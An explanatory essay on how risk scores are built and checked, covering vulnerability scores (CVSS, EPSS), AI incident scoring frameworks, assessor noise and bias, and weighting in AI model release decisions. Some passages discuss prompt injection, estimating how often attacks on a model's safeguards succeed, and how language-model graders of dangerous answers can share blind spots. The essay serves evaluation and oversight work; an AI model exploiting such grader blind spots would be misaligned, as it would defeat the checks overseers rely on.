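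| Vulnerabilities | Share selected | What counts as an attack | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by December 2022 (Jacobs and colleagues) | 15% | Sensors detect an attempt | 33.5% | 90.4% |
| Published March to December 2025 (Martinuz and Ceravolo) | 5% | US list adds it | 5 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Published January to March 2026 (Martinuz and Ceravolo) | 5% | US list adds it | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

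Picking at random would have caught about two of the 40 in 2025, so CVSS did somewhat better than chance and EPSS did much better. The 2026 figures are too small to show which did better. In both periods, more than half of the vulnerabilities that later joined the list were in neither selection. The test also puts both systems at a disadvantage because it leaves out vulnerabilities that were on the list by day 30 (92 in the 2025 group), which defenders most needed to be warned about. With scores from day 7, EPSS caught 23 of 60 in 2025 and CVSS caught 14.

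Ties make the CVSS results less reliable. In the 2025 group, 3,743 vulnerabilities scored exactly 9.8, the same as the easy internet attack worked out above, but only 1,678 of the 1,919 places were available to them. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave those places to the vulnerabilities published first. Other ways of breaking the tie would have caught between three and nine of the 40, and between one and five of the 11 in 2026, so the tie-break could decide which system did better in 2026. A company that says it fixes vulnerabilities in order of CVSS score may be choosing most of them by date, or by the order in which its software lists them.

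Who supplied the score also matters. One vulnerability from December 2025 had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider after a week. By day 30 it had an 8.8 from the national database, too low for the top 5 percent. Over the same weeks its EPSS forecast rose from 3.5 to 64 percent, and in March 2026 it was added to the list of exploited vulnerabilities.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, are much more critical of EPSS. They found that fewer than 20 percent of the vulnerabilities they studied from the US list had ever had an EPSS forecast above 50 percent before being listed, and they conclude that EPSS rarely predicts exploitation. But 50 percent is too high a threshold for a rare event. If 4 percent of vulnerabilities are attacked in a month, a forecast of 10 percent is a strong warning, and the cut-off that caught 82 percent of attacked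 vulnerabilities in 2022 was 8.8 percent. Their finding that about 22 percent of the listed vulnerabilities had no EPSS score until it was too late is harder to answer.

EPSS is also limited by its sensors, which mostly monitor systems connected to the public internet. Hellsten and colleagues compared four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that hackers attacked in 2015, and the results differed greatly on where the risk was. Devices in electrical substations get very low EPSS forecasts because criminals can't easily make money from them. A state that wants to cause a blackout has other motives, so a grid operator who ranks vulnerabilities by EPSS is relying on weights fitted to different attackers.

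The model also has to be refitted as attacks change. Empirical Security, the company behind EPSS, released a fifth version in June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version scores 0.63 on data from May 2026, compared with 0.51 for the fourth version. The third version scored 0.78 on the same kind of measure in 2022. The drop since then doesn't prove that attacks have become harder to predict, because the measure depends on how common attacks are. The company also says that Anthropic has recommended EPSS to teams preparing for a surge in vulnerabilities as AI advances. If AI also changes which vulnerabilities are worth attacking, past records will be a worse guide for a while, and the developers would find this out by comparing predictions with actual attacks each month.

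Even with a perfect forecast of attacks, a team would still have to decide what to fix first, because an unlikely attack on a hospital may matter more than a likely one on a restaurant's website. The team can multiply the probability of an attack by the damage it would do, but somebody has to choose a value weight for how much worse one kind of damage is than another. If the team keeps the probability separate from that weight, it can at least check the forecast.

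### AI versions of the vulnerability score

Some researchers want a similar score for the failures of AI systems. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, into 29 groups. Examples are discriminatory outcomes and prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into a model's input to make it misbehave. Each group gets a likelihood (L) from 0 to 5, based on how many reports it has, and an impact (I) from 0 to 5, which relies heavily on expert judgment. With the default settings, the score is:

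U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

The other five ratings run from 0 to 1 and describe the system: how sensitive its context is (C), its governance (G), its technical exposure (T), its exposure to the public (E) and the risk that remains after safeguards (R). For a public chatbot, the default ratings are 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60. Together they add 0.438 to the score of every vulnerability, including those in two groups whose likelihood is 0. Even with the worst possible combination of likelihood and impact, a vulnerability scores 0.770. None of the chatbot's vulnerabilities can therefore be rated critical, which requires at least 0.85, or minimal, which requires less than 0.30. The five ratings hold 65 percent of the weight but don't affect how the chatbot's vulnerabilities rank against each other, because they add the same amount to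 each score.

The curve in the first formula makes the most dangerous combinations stand out less, which is the opposite of what Muhammad and colleagues say. Raising L × I from 5 to 10 adds 0.087 to the final score, but raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.014.

A more basic problem with the governance rating is that it raises the risk score for signs of both danger and safety. A system gets a high rating if the law treats it as high-risk, which is plausibly a sign of danger, but also if its owner has thorough, externally audited controls, which ought to be a sign of safety. Dawes's random weights worked because each predictor at least had the right sign, whereas the governance rating has the wrong sign when it reflects good controls.

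To test the score, the team ran simulations that varied the inputs slightly, by up to 10 percent for likelihood and impact, and recalculated it thousands of times. The middle result was always close to the original score, which was almost inevitable because the simulations drew their inputs from a narrow range around the original ones. This kind of sensitivity analysis can't test whether the ratings or the weights are related to future failures. Muhammad and colleagues report no comparison with later incidents, though they acknowledge that incident databases are incomplete because of underreporting.

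Such a comparison would be difficult even with better reporting. EPSS covers every published vulnerability, including the roughly 94 percent for which its developers' sensors never detected an attack, while the AI Incident Database contains only failures. Without a list of the systems that used the same technology and did not fail, nobody can tell whether 57 reports of discriminatory outcomes mean that hiring and lending systems often discriminate or just that many such systems are in use. A register of deployed AI systems would improve scores like this more than another formula would.

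A related proposal from the same university, *Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework* (2026), turns a similar score into a decision about deployment. It also rates the evidence for how well people can trace the system's decisions and how well they can explain them. It sensibly uses the lower rating, so that good explanations can't make up for missing records. But the printed rule allows a system with a risk score of 0.85 or more to go into full use if its evidence is good enough, while a system that scores below 0.30 may run only in a research sandbox, however good its evidence. The article calls the score "Governance Readiness Score" in one place and "Governance Risk Score" in another, which may be why a high score indicates both high risk and readiness for deployment.

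The framework's evaluation uses five demonstration cases, none from a real deployment, and reports that the decisions were stable and consistent. A rule that scored high risks as low could also give stable and consistent decisions, so this result doesn't show that the decisions were right. If a developer of EPSS reversed a sign by accident, comparing its scores with the next month's attacks would reveal the mistake.

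### Scored questionnaires

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment uses a simpler formula, and the government set the points before any department described its system. The tool assigns one of four impact levels, with boundaries at risk scores of 25, 50 and 75 percent. If a department has enough mitigation points, the tool reduces its risk score by 15 percent before assigning the level.

The mitigation credit therefore changes the level only of systems just above a boundary. It moves a system from Level III to Level II if the risk score is between 51 and 58 percent. A system with 102 risk points scores 60 percent, and the credit reduces this to 51 percent, which is still Level III. Its department has the same duties whether it earns all 77 mitigation points or none, so the score gives it no incentive to add safeguards.

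Read as a forecast, the credit implies that good safeguards reduce risk by the same 15 percent in a visa system as in a benefits system, and that safeguards just below the threshold don't reduce it at all. Departments could use records of administrative decisions to correct this forecast. They could count how often people successfully challenge an automated decision, then check whether the count rises with the risk score.

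The comparison would need care because higher levels bring stricter review and more human involvement. A low rate of successful challenges at Level III could mean either that the questions are bad at finding risky systems or that the extra duties work. Comparing systems within one level, where the duties are the same, would help distinguish between these explanations. Some people also never learn that they can challenge a decision, and their cases would be missing.

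The 60-question framework from the National Fair Housing Alliance's Responsible AI Lab goes further by devoting one of its eight steps to fairness metrics. The Lab objects that existing assessments rely on general descriptions instead of quantitative tests of fairness, and that they leave out the people a system affects. With a fairness metric, a lender can measure an actual outcome, such as how often its system turns down equally creditworthy applicants from different groups, whereas most questionnaires record only intentions.

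However, the Lab reports no evidence that systems with worse profiles go on to do more harm, and it presents the framework as a first step. The profile is also meant to show whether a system's benefits are in proportion to its risks. Records of harm alone couldn't settle that, because it depends on how much harm to some applicants is acceptable in exchange for better service to others.

Both questionnaires can be useful without validation because they make departments and lenders look at the same issues every time, as the structured forms in the medical studies did for doctors. But unvalidated scores don't justify the belief that a system at 45 percent is safer than one at 53 percent.

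### Harms too rare to fit weights

Even the best record of catastrophes would be nearly empty, with too little data to fit even one scoring weight. If the true risk were 63 percent a year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of three years passing without a catastrophe. By the usual statistical standard, three quiet years therefore rule out only annual risks above 63 percent, and ten quiet years would rule out only those above 26 percent.

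One way around this is to estimate the parts of a catastrophe separately. Ziosi and colleagues point to two proposals from 2025, by Campos and colleagues and by Wisakanto and colleagues, that adapt risk management from nuclear power and aviation to advanced AI. Engineers in those industries can't wait for enough accidents to count, so they break an accident down into the failures that would have to happen first. A model of AI misuse can do the same:

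expected catastrophes per year = attempts per year × chance of passing step 1 × chance of passing step 2 × …

Suppose 50 groups a year try to cause a long blackout by hacking a power grid. Experts estimate that 10 percent of them get into the operator's network, that 20 percent of those reach the control systems, and that 5 percent of those manage to keep the power off. Multiplying these figures gives 0.05 long blackouts a year, or an average of one every 20 years. A developer then reports that its new AI model solves most of the tasks on a hacking benchmark. The experts judge that with this model's help 30 percent of groups would get into the network, which triples the estimate to 0.15 a year. They use the benchmark result as evidence about one step, whereas a weighted sum would add it as another score and require someone to invent a weight for it.

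The result is only as good as the experts' numbers, and multiplying them compounds their errors. If each of the three percentages could be wrong by a factor of three, all in the same direction, the first estimate could be 27 times too high or too low. The true figure could then be anywhere between one blackout in 540 years and more than one a year. Independent errors would partly cancel, but experts who read the same papers and talk to each other probably don't make independent errors. Running thousands of simulations on these numbers shows how wide the range is but, as with CORTEX, not whether the range is in the right place.

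Still, this kind of model allows checks that a score doesn't. No event could contradict a CORTEX score of 0.77. The blackout model predicts that, before the new AI model appears, about one group a year reaches a grid's control systems (50 × 10 percent × 20 percent). If investigators find six such break-ins in a year, at least one of the first three numbers is almost certainly too low, and the modellers can learn this without waiting for a blackout. They can also test the effect of AI on a single step by giving some volunteers the model and others only ordinary tools, then comparing how many get into a practice network. And they can ask the experts for forecasts that can be checked within months, such as the next model's benchmark result, and rely more on the experts who forecast well.

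The last step is the hardest to check. Nobody has seen enough groups reach the control systems to know whether 5 percent of them would succeed, and an expert who is good at predicting benchmark results may not be good at predicting that. When a developer publishes such an estimate, readers need to see each step separately, with its source, because the total looks equally precise whether the numbers behind it come from hundreds of break-ins or from a single discussion.

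## Whether rubrics make assessors agree, and whether agreement means accuracy

Assessors often check a score against each other's scores when nobody can check it against what later happened. If five people read the same evidence about a model and give it nearly the same rating, the rating seems reliable. Organisations try to produce this agreement with a rubric, a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. But people who use the same rubric often still disagree, and even when they agree, they can all be wrong.

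### Noise and bias

Noise is the scatter between assessors who judge the same case, and bias is the error they share. If noise is the standard deviation of their scores, and bias is the distance from their average to the truth, then:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose four assessors estimate what percentage of serious attempts to get past a model's safeguards would succeed, and the true figure is 60%. The developer then introduces a rubric that bases the estimate on how well the model resists a standard list of known attacks.

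| | Estimates | Average | Bias² | Noise² | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rubric | 20, 35, 45, 60 | 40 | 400 | 212.5 | 612.5 |
| With the rubric | 38, 39, 41, 42 | 40 | 400 | 2.5 | 402.5 |

The rubric removes nearly all the noise, and with it about a third of the total error. It doesn't reduce the bias, because real attackers also use methods that aren't on the list. Every assessor is now at least 18 points from the truth, although one had it exactly right before. Readers also can no longer tell from disagreement among the estimates that the assessors didn't know the answer.

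The developer could have got the same 40 by averaging the first four estimates. Averaging independent assessors' estimates divides noise² by the number of assessors and leaves bias unchanged. A rubric is therefore most useful when only one or two people score each case, because the result would otherwise depend on who scored it.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, divide noise into three kinds, following the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise arises because some assessors are stricter than others on every case. Pattern noise arises when an assessor is harsher than others on one type of case and milder on another. Occasion noise, the variation in one person's scores from day to day, lowers the consistency term in the lens model. Two perfectly consistent judges can still disagree because of level or pattern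 noise.

### Structure in interviews and strategic decisions

Structured scoring has its best record in hiring. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores each answer on a written scale. Research has generally found that these interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones, in which the interviewer chats with the applicant and forms an impression. This is stronger support than agreement alone, because employers later see how the people they hired performed. Even so, if a question favors smooth talkers, every interviewer who follows the scale will overrate them.

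Kahneman, Sibony and Dan Lovallo drew on this research for a method they call the mediating assessments protocol, which they describe in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. It is meant for large one-off choices, such as whether to buy a company. Principus' *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, a short summary of the article, lists its core elements, which a committee deciding whether to release an AI model could apply like this:

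1. The committee defines the separate assessments in advance, for example resistance to misuse, reliability, security and benefit to users.
2. Assessors make each assessment from the facts, independently of the others. The person scoring security doesn't know that the misuse tests went well.
3. The committee makes its overall judgment only when all the assessments are complete.

The second step guards against a first impression spreading from one criterion to the next. If it spreads, the four scores will agree but reflect little more than one opinion. The third step leaves room for holistic judgment at the end. In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman described an essential purpose of the protocol as "basically to delay intuition". The protocol therefore doesn't need weights, and a committee that uses it can't claim that a formula made the decision.

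The evidence from hiring supports the protocol only indirectly. An employer sees hundreds of applicants for similar jobs and can learn which questions work. A committee that decides on a few model releases a year has to guess which assessments matter. If it leaves out an important one, scoring the others independently won't reveal the omission.

### Grant reviewers who share a form

Research funders have had reviewers use the same criteria for years, but the reviewers still disagree. In the 2010s, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had reviewers score proposals from 1 to 9 on significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment, and on overall impact. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) analysed an experiment in which 412 scientists used these criteria to score 48 real proposals, with about 26 people scoring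 each one.

The usual measure here is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. The rest comes from differences between reviewers and from chance. For overall impact, Forscher and colleagues put the reliability of three reviewers' average at 0.2, and estimated that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. A standard formula connects these figures, where r is the reliability of one reviewer and k is the number of reviewers:

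reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Both figures imply an r of about 0.08. At that level, a funder would need about 36 reviewers per proposal to reach a reliability of 0.75, which many researchers treat as the minimum for "good".

Low reliability also limits accuracy. If the noise is unrelated to how a project turns out, the correlation between the scores and the outcome can't exceed the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.2, that limit is about 0.45, even if reviewers share no bias. Greater agreement raises the limit but doesn't ensure that the scores are accurate.

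The 48 proposals were harder to tell apart than an ordinary batch, because NIH eventually funded all of them, half after revision. Hesselberg and colleagues studied a more typical range, with 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Applications usually had three to five reviewers, and the average of their scores had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

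The same data show that a single agreement figure can mislead. At the Foundation Dam, scores were on average only 0.54 points from the mean for the same application on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap of the four funders. It also had the lowest reliability (0.18), because most of its applications scored about the same. At the Kavli Trust, the average gap was 1.00 point, but reliability was higher (0.26) because the applications differed more. An AI assessor who reports that raters were "within half a point" should therefore also report how far apart the systems' scores were.

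This may explain an apparent exception. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that reviewers of proposals to a European Union research programme agreed very closely, even before discussing their scores. They suggest this is partly because the proposals were of high quality. If nearly every proposal deserves a high score, reviewers can agree closely and still be unable to pick the best.

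Discussion makes panel members agree, but perhaps only with each other. In a re-creation of the NIH process, 43 reviewers scored 25 applications. NIH (2017) reported their agreement as a coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. Within panels, it rose to 0.67 after discussion. Between panels it was −0.05, so the panels' final scores for the same applications agreed no better than chance. Each panel had good reason to think it had reached a considered view, but an applicant's result depended on which panel scored the application. A company with a single release committee would never see this kind of disagreement, because it has no second committee to compare with the first.

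Several remedies do little to reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that correcting every reviewer's scores for strictness would reduce it by only about 1.5 percent, so little of it was level noise. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the topic disagreed about 15 percent more than panel members, perhaps because they noticed problems that specialists disagree about. In-depth reviews reduced disagreement by about 6 percent. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and worked examples of each score to help more, but still only a little.

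### Security professionals with the same vulnerability

A funder's criteria are broad, and reviewers may reasonably differ about what "innovation" means. CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, uses much narrower questions and comes with official guidance on answering them. As noted earlier, its equation closely matches specialists' judgments of how severe a given set of answers is, but that finding didn't cover whether people give the same answers for the same flaw.

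Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. One common type of flaw lets an attacker plant malicious code on a web page. For this type, 58 percent answered that a user has to do something for the attack to work, and most of the others answered that nobody does. The official guidance counts visiting the page as doing something. In the earlier example of an easy internet attack, answering that a user has to do something is enough to lower the severity from "critical" to "high".

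The results were worst for the question about scope, which asks whether an attack can spread beyond the flawed component. For each of the five flaws the study examined for this question, about 60 percent of respondents answered no and 40 percent yes. The agreement coefficients were between 0.04 and 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement. By the official examples, the right answer was no for three of the flaws and yes for the other two, so the majority was wrong on two. A larger panel would be even more likely to get those two wrong. If each rater independently has a 60 percent chance of answering no, the majority of a 25-person panel will answer no about 85 percent of the time, whether or not that is correct.

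Neither years of using CVSS nor attending an official course had a detectable effect on how many answers participants got right. Those who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30 percent of participants had never opened it. This suggests that adding the guidance on hard cases to the online calculator most people use would be an easy way to improve accuracy.

The study also measured occasion noise. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had originally scored. The flaws had not changed, but 68 percent of these participants put at least one into a different severity category. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 changed category.

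Wunder and colleagues chose questions and flaws that experienced users had described as troublesome, so average disagreement across all CVSS scores is probably lower. But the flaws were of common types, including the top three on a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Some participants also described working backwards from a score. One gave an answer he called arbitrary because it was the only way to get the low score he thought the problem deserved. This is a small example of how scoring disguises judgment, because the published score appears to follow from eight factual answers even though he chose one of them to produce it.

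Even so, about three quarters of participants considered CVSS useful. One wrote that he liked it for its questions but disliked the scoring.

### Intelligence analysts with a matrix

US and UK intelligence services recommend that their analysts weigh explanations with a rubric called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, and rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. The analyst then counts only the inconsistent ratings and favours the hypothesis with the fewest. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

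The adding rule discards information, so it ranks a hypothesis barely related to any of ten clues above one that fits nine perfectly and the tenth badly. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 UK analysts, a random half of whom had just had half a day of training in it. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They received the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, such as his language and clothing, and the percentage of each tribe that each fact described.

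The training changed how people worked. Of the 25 trained analysts, 23 listed all 12 facts, compared with 17 of the 25 untrained analysts. Fifteen trained analysts tested whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed, compared with one untrained analyst. But 36 percent of the trained analysts chose the most probable tribe, compared with 33 percent of the untrained analysts. Guessing would have produced 25 percent.

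The technique's lack of guidance on using tribe size probably contributed. Dhami and colleagues calculated that the man had a 46 percent chance of belonging to the Conda tribe, which made up 30 percent of the population, and an 8 percent chance of belonging to the Acanda, which made up 5 percent. Dividing each tribe's probability by its share of the population gives about 1.5 for the Conda and 1.6 for the Acanda, so the 12 facts fit both tribes about equally well, and the Conda are more likely only because the tribe is larger. Three of the 25 trained analysts used tribe size, compared with 13 of the others. A rubric that omits a relevant fact can thus draw the attention of everyone who follows it away from something they might have considered on their own.

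The training didn't make individual analysts more consistent either. Only one trained analyst applied the rating rule in the same way to every piece of evidence. Nine trained analysts reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, whereas all 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning Dhami and colleagues could follow reached conclusions that matched it. Consistency did seem to help. Across both groups, four of the five analysts who were consistent in rating the evidence chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the other 29, but five people are too few to prove much.

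The experiment measured accuracy and each analyst's consistency, but not agreement between analysts. Real intelligence problems also rarely come with exact percentages. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports a later test in which the matrix may have worked better with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns.

### AI risk rubrics and model graders

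Similar hopes lie behind new rubrics for AI risk. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, want to replace guesses about likelihood and impact with 64 factors that an assessor can observe, such as the sensitivity of the data a system uses. As a rule of thumb, a risk starts at 1 on a five-point scale and rises by one for each relevant factor. A system with many users and very sensitive, very valuable data therefore gets at least a 4 for the impact of a data leak. The overall score can then follow this formula:

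risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

Assessors may well agree more on whether a system has many users than on how bad a leak would be. But the count also depends on how many factors the designers happened to list under each heading, and once a risk has four factors, a fifth adds nothing. A more serious flaw is that the formula gives a risk of zero whenever assessors give a system's controls the top rating of 5, even if likelihood and impact are both at their maximum. A team that is too optimistic about its safeguards could all agree on a risk score of zero.

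Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that the framework needs testing in real organisations, and give no data on agreement or accuracy. Forscher and colleagues report that NIH reviewers agreed most on the quality of the investigator, possibly because they could count publications and past grants. Such counts are reliable but don't necessarily identify good science. Counting a developer's published safety documents would probably make assessors agree for the same reason.

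Developers also use language models as graders. The grader receives a rubric and another model's answer, for instance to a request for help with a cyberattack, and returns a score. One grader can mark thousands of answers under the same instructions, which removes the differences between human markers, but any systematic mistake it makes affects the whole evaluation. Running it five times on each answer reduces the variation between runs, the equivalent of occasion noise, without correcting systematic mistakes.

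Measuring how often a grader agrees with human experts is the simplest check, but it can be nearly worthless when dangerous answers are rare. If experts judge 50 of 1,000 answers to be dangerous, a grader that marks every answer as safe agrees with them 95 percent of the time but catches none of the dangerous ones. Developers should therefore report the share of dangerous answers that the grader catches, along with its false alarms.

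A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two graders misses 10 of the 50 dangerous answers and neither raises false alarms. If their mistakes are independent, they will have only about two misses in common and will disagree about 16 other answers, which a human can examine. If they miss the same 10, they will agree on all 1,000 answers, so perfect agreement is the worse result here. Models trained on similar text plausibly make some of the same mistakes, so two graders from different developers may be less independent than they appear.

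To find shared mistakes, people have to look at answers that both graders passed. In the example there are 960 of these, and a random check of 100 would find at least one of the 10 dangerous answers about two times in three. The experts who do the checking should first score some answers separately, because a grader can't closely match experts who disagree with each other. The experts may also share a bias, which a grader adjusted to agree with them would reproduce. For some criteria, a direct test can settle whether an answer meets them. For example, if the criterion is whether an answer would help someone break into a computer network, a tester can follow the answer on a practice network and see whether it works.

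## How scales, conflicting criteria and averaging decide the ranking

Accurate scores don't guarantee a sound ranking, because the arithmetic that combines them can also change which option comes first. Staged access came first in the release committee's ranking with 6.7, ahead of full access with 6.5 and delay with 6.0. Even if everyone on the committee agrees about the three plans' scores, a change in the scales, the weights or the list of criteria can put either of the other plans first.

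### A weight depends on its scale

Assessors can define the ends of a scoring scale in advance or take them from the worst and best options under comparison. The Department for Communities and Local Government calls the first a global scale and the second a local one. Suppose the committee switches from a global scale to a local one but keeps its weights. The worst plan on each criterion now gets 0 and the best gets 10. Reliability drops out of the scoring because the plans tie on it.

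| Release plan | Misuse safety (weight 0.3) | Security (0.2) | User benefit (0.3) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Staged access | 6 | 5 | 6.25 | 4.7 |
| Delay | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |

Delay now wins, although neither the plans nor the weights have changed. The original security scores ran only from 6 to 8, so stretching them across the new ten-point range makes each original point count five times as much. User benefit scores ran from 1 to 9, so each of their original points counts only 1.25 times as much. Without discussing it, the committee has quadrupled the value of an original security point relative to an original user benefit point, from two thirds to about 2.7.

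Steele, Carmel and colleagues (2009), in *Uses and Misuses of Multicriteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) in Environmental Decision Making*, don't doubt that methods based on weighted averages can help, but they warn that if people hold the weights constant, the ranking from any such method depends on the scoring scales. "Misuse safety has a weight of 0.3" is therefore incomplete without the scoring scale, just as "the temperature rose by ten degrees" is incomplete without Celsius or Fahrenheit.

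The remedy is to change the weights along with the scales. To keep the original trade-offs, the committee has to multiply each weight by the range that the plans covered on the old scale, then divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1:

- misuse safety: 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which becomes 0.35
- security: 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which becomes 0.09
- user benefit: 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which becomes 0.56

With these weights, staged access gets 6.0, full access 5.6 and delay 4.4, the same order as at the start. According to the department's manual, choosing between local and global scales should not change the ranking. That is true if people adjust their weights to the new ranges, but they often do not.

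Another problem with local scales is that a new option can move the ends of the scale. Steele and colleagues compare the effect of scales to a well-known criticism of the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which derives scores and weights by comparing items two at a time. The criticism is that adding one option can reverse the order of two unrelated ones.

The same thing can happen to the release committee. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan, to let anybody download the model, and it scores 1 on misuse safety, 7 on reliability, 0 on security and 9 on user benefit on the original scale. Nobody should choose it, since full access is at least as good on every criterion. But it lowers the bottom of the misuse safety and security scales, which shrinks the differences between the other plans on those criteria. With the weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, staged access now gets 5.9, full access 5.6, delay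 5.0 and the download plan 3.0, so adding the fourth plan has moved delay from first place to third.

### Why weights matter when criteria conflict

With the original scores, shifting weight between misuse safety and user benefit can make any of the three plans win, even with reliability and security fixed at 0.2 each.

| Weight on misuse safety | Weight on user benefit | Full access | Staged access | Delay |
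|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | **7.0** | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.5 | **6.7** | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 | **7.6** |

Staged access wins only if the weight on misuse safety is between about 0.27 and 0.40. Few people could say with confidence that their weight is 0.30 rather than 0.25, so the committee's first result was not very secure.

The finding that even random weights predict well does not apply here, because it holds only for predictors that are unrelated or rise together. Across the three release plans, misuse safety and user benefit have a correlation of −0.97. Suppose one committee gives misuse safety twice the weight of user benefit, another does the reverse, and both use only these two criteria on a common scale. Their totals would have a correlation of about −0.7, by the formula given earlier for two such predictors, so the committees would rank the plans in nearly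 opposite orders.

The Department for Communities and Local Government reports that multicriteria models are "often remarkably insensitive to many scores and weights", because scores on many of the criteria rise and fall together. That is probably true of a long list that includes some poor options, but it is less likely to be true of a shortlist. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and sensible people drop dominated options early. If there are only two criteria, any remaining option that beats another on one must lose to it on the other. With more criteria the conflict is weaker, but dropping dominated options still removes many of the comparisons that didn't depend on the weights.

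A result that depends on the weights can still help a divided committee. According to the manual, interest groups tend to argue about their differences and overlook an option that does fairly well for everyone. In the table, staged access ranks second under both sets of weights, 0.4 points below the top option with the benefit-heavy weights and 0.7 below with the safety-heavy ones. Delay falls 1.8 points below the top option with the benefit-heavy weights, and full access falls 2.1 below with the safety-heavy ones. The committee could reasonably settle on staged access without agreeing on a single set of weights, as long as it explained the decision as a compromise.

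### When strengths hide a fatal weakness

In the manual's main worked example, a family wants to buy a toaster. They consider six models recommended by a consumer magazine and a Tefal that the magazine left out because it had too many drawbacks. The family scores all seven on six criteria. The Tefal gets 0 out of 100 for drawbacks, the lowest of the seven, but wins easily with a total of 70 because it is cheap, toasts evenly and has an adjustable slot. Drawbacks carry only a tenth of the weight. If the family raised that weight and kept the others in proportion, the Tefal would still win until drawbacks carried about a fifth of the total.

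That may be fine for a toaster, depending on the drawbacks, but a release plan is different. A plan could score 9 on misuse safety, reliability and user benefit but 0 on security, because a thief could easily copy the model. Its weighted sum would be 7.2, higher than those of the three real plans. Yet the 9 for misuse safety can't make up for the 0, because it means little once somebody has stolen the model.

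A minimum score of 5 on security would reject this plan and keep the other three. According to the manual, such a minimum usually also deals with the "it depends" problem, because people can judge misuse safety on its own once every remaining plan is reasonably secure. In the official guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, analysts rate options red, amber or green on the factors critical to success and dismiss any option with a red rating before assigning any weights.

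Gates have a drawback too. With a gate of 5 on security, a plan that scores 4.9 fails whatever its other merits, while above the gate an extra tenth of a point adds only 0.02 to a plan's total. If assessors' scores are uncertain by a point either way, chance will decide whether some plans pass. A committee can defend a gate more easily if it describes what would go wrong below that score, for example that a moderately skilled criminal group could steal the model. The Government Analysis Function also advises taking care not to make the acceptable range narrower than necessary.

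Another way to penalise weak spots is to multiply the scores, using the weights as exponents:

total = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

When scores are multiplied, a 0 on any criterion makes the total 0, so the insecure plan comes last without a gate. Staged access gets 6.7, full access 6.2 and delay only 4.3, because delay's score of 1 on user benefit also pulls its total down sharply. A committee that considers poor security fatal but a lack of benefit only disappointing should therefore prefer a gate on security. Multiplication also requires a true zero on every scale. On a local scale, where the worst plan on each criterion scores 0, any plan that came last on one criterion would get a total of 0, however good it was.

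### Counting the same thing twice

Overlapping criteria give extra weight to whatever they share. Suppose the developer's sales team asks the committee to add customer demand as a fifth criterion. The plans score 9, 6 and 1 on it, the same as on user benefit, since customers want the model because it is useful to them. The committee gives it a weight of 0.1 and divides all the weights by 1.1 so they still add up to 1. Full access now gets 6.7 and staged access 6.6, so the extra criterion has changed the winner. Adding it had the same effect as raising the weight on user benefit from 0.30 to 0.36, which the committee would have been less likely to agree to if the sales team had asked for it directly.

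A long questionnaire can easily give topics unintended weights. If every question is worth the same number of points, ten questions about documentation and two about security give documentation five times as much weight as security.

However, criteria can be correlated without overlapping, and the UK sources differ on how to recognise overlap. Under the options-appraisal guidance, analysts should avoid criteria where performance on one directly affects performance on another, but correlation alone is no reason to drop a criterion. The Department for Communities and Local Government also allows criteria that are causally linked. For example, cars with well-appointed interiors tend to cost more, but a buyer can care about both comfort and price without counting anything twice.

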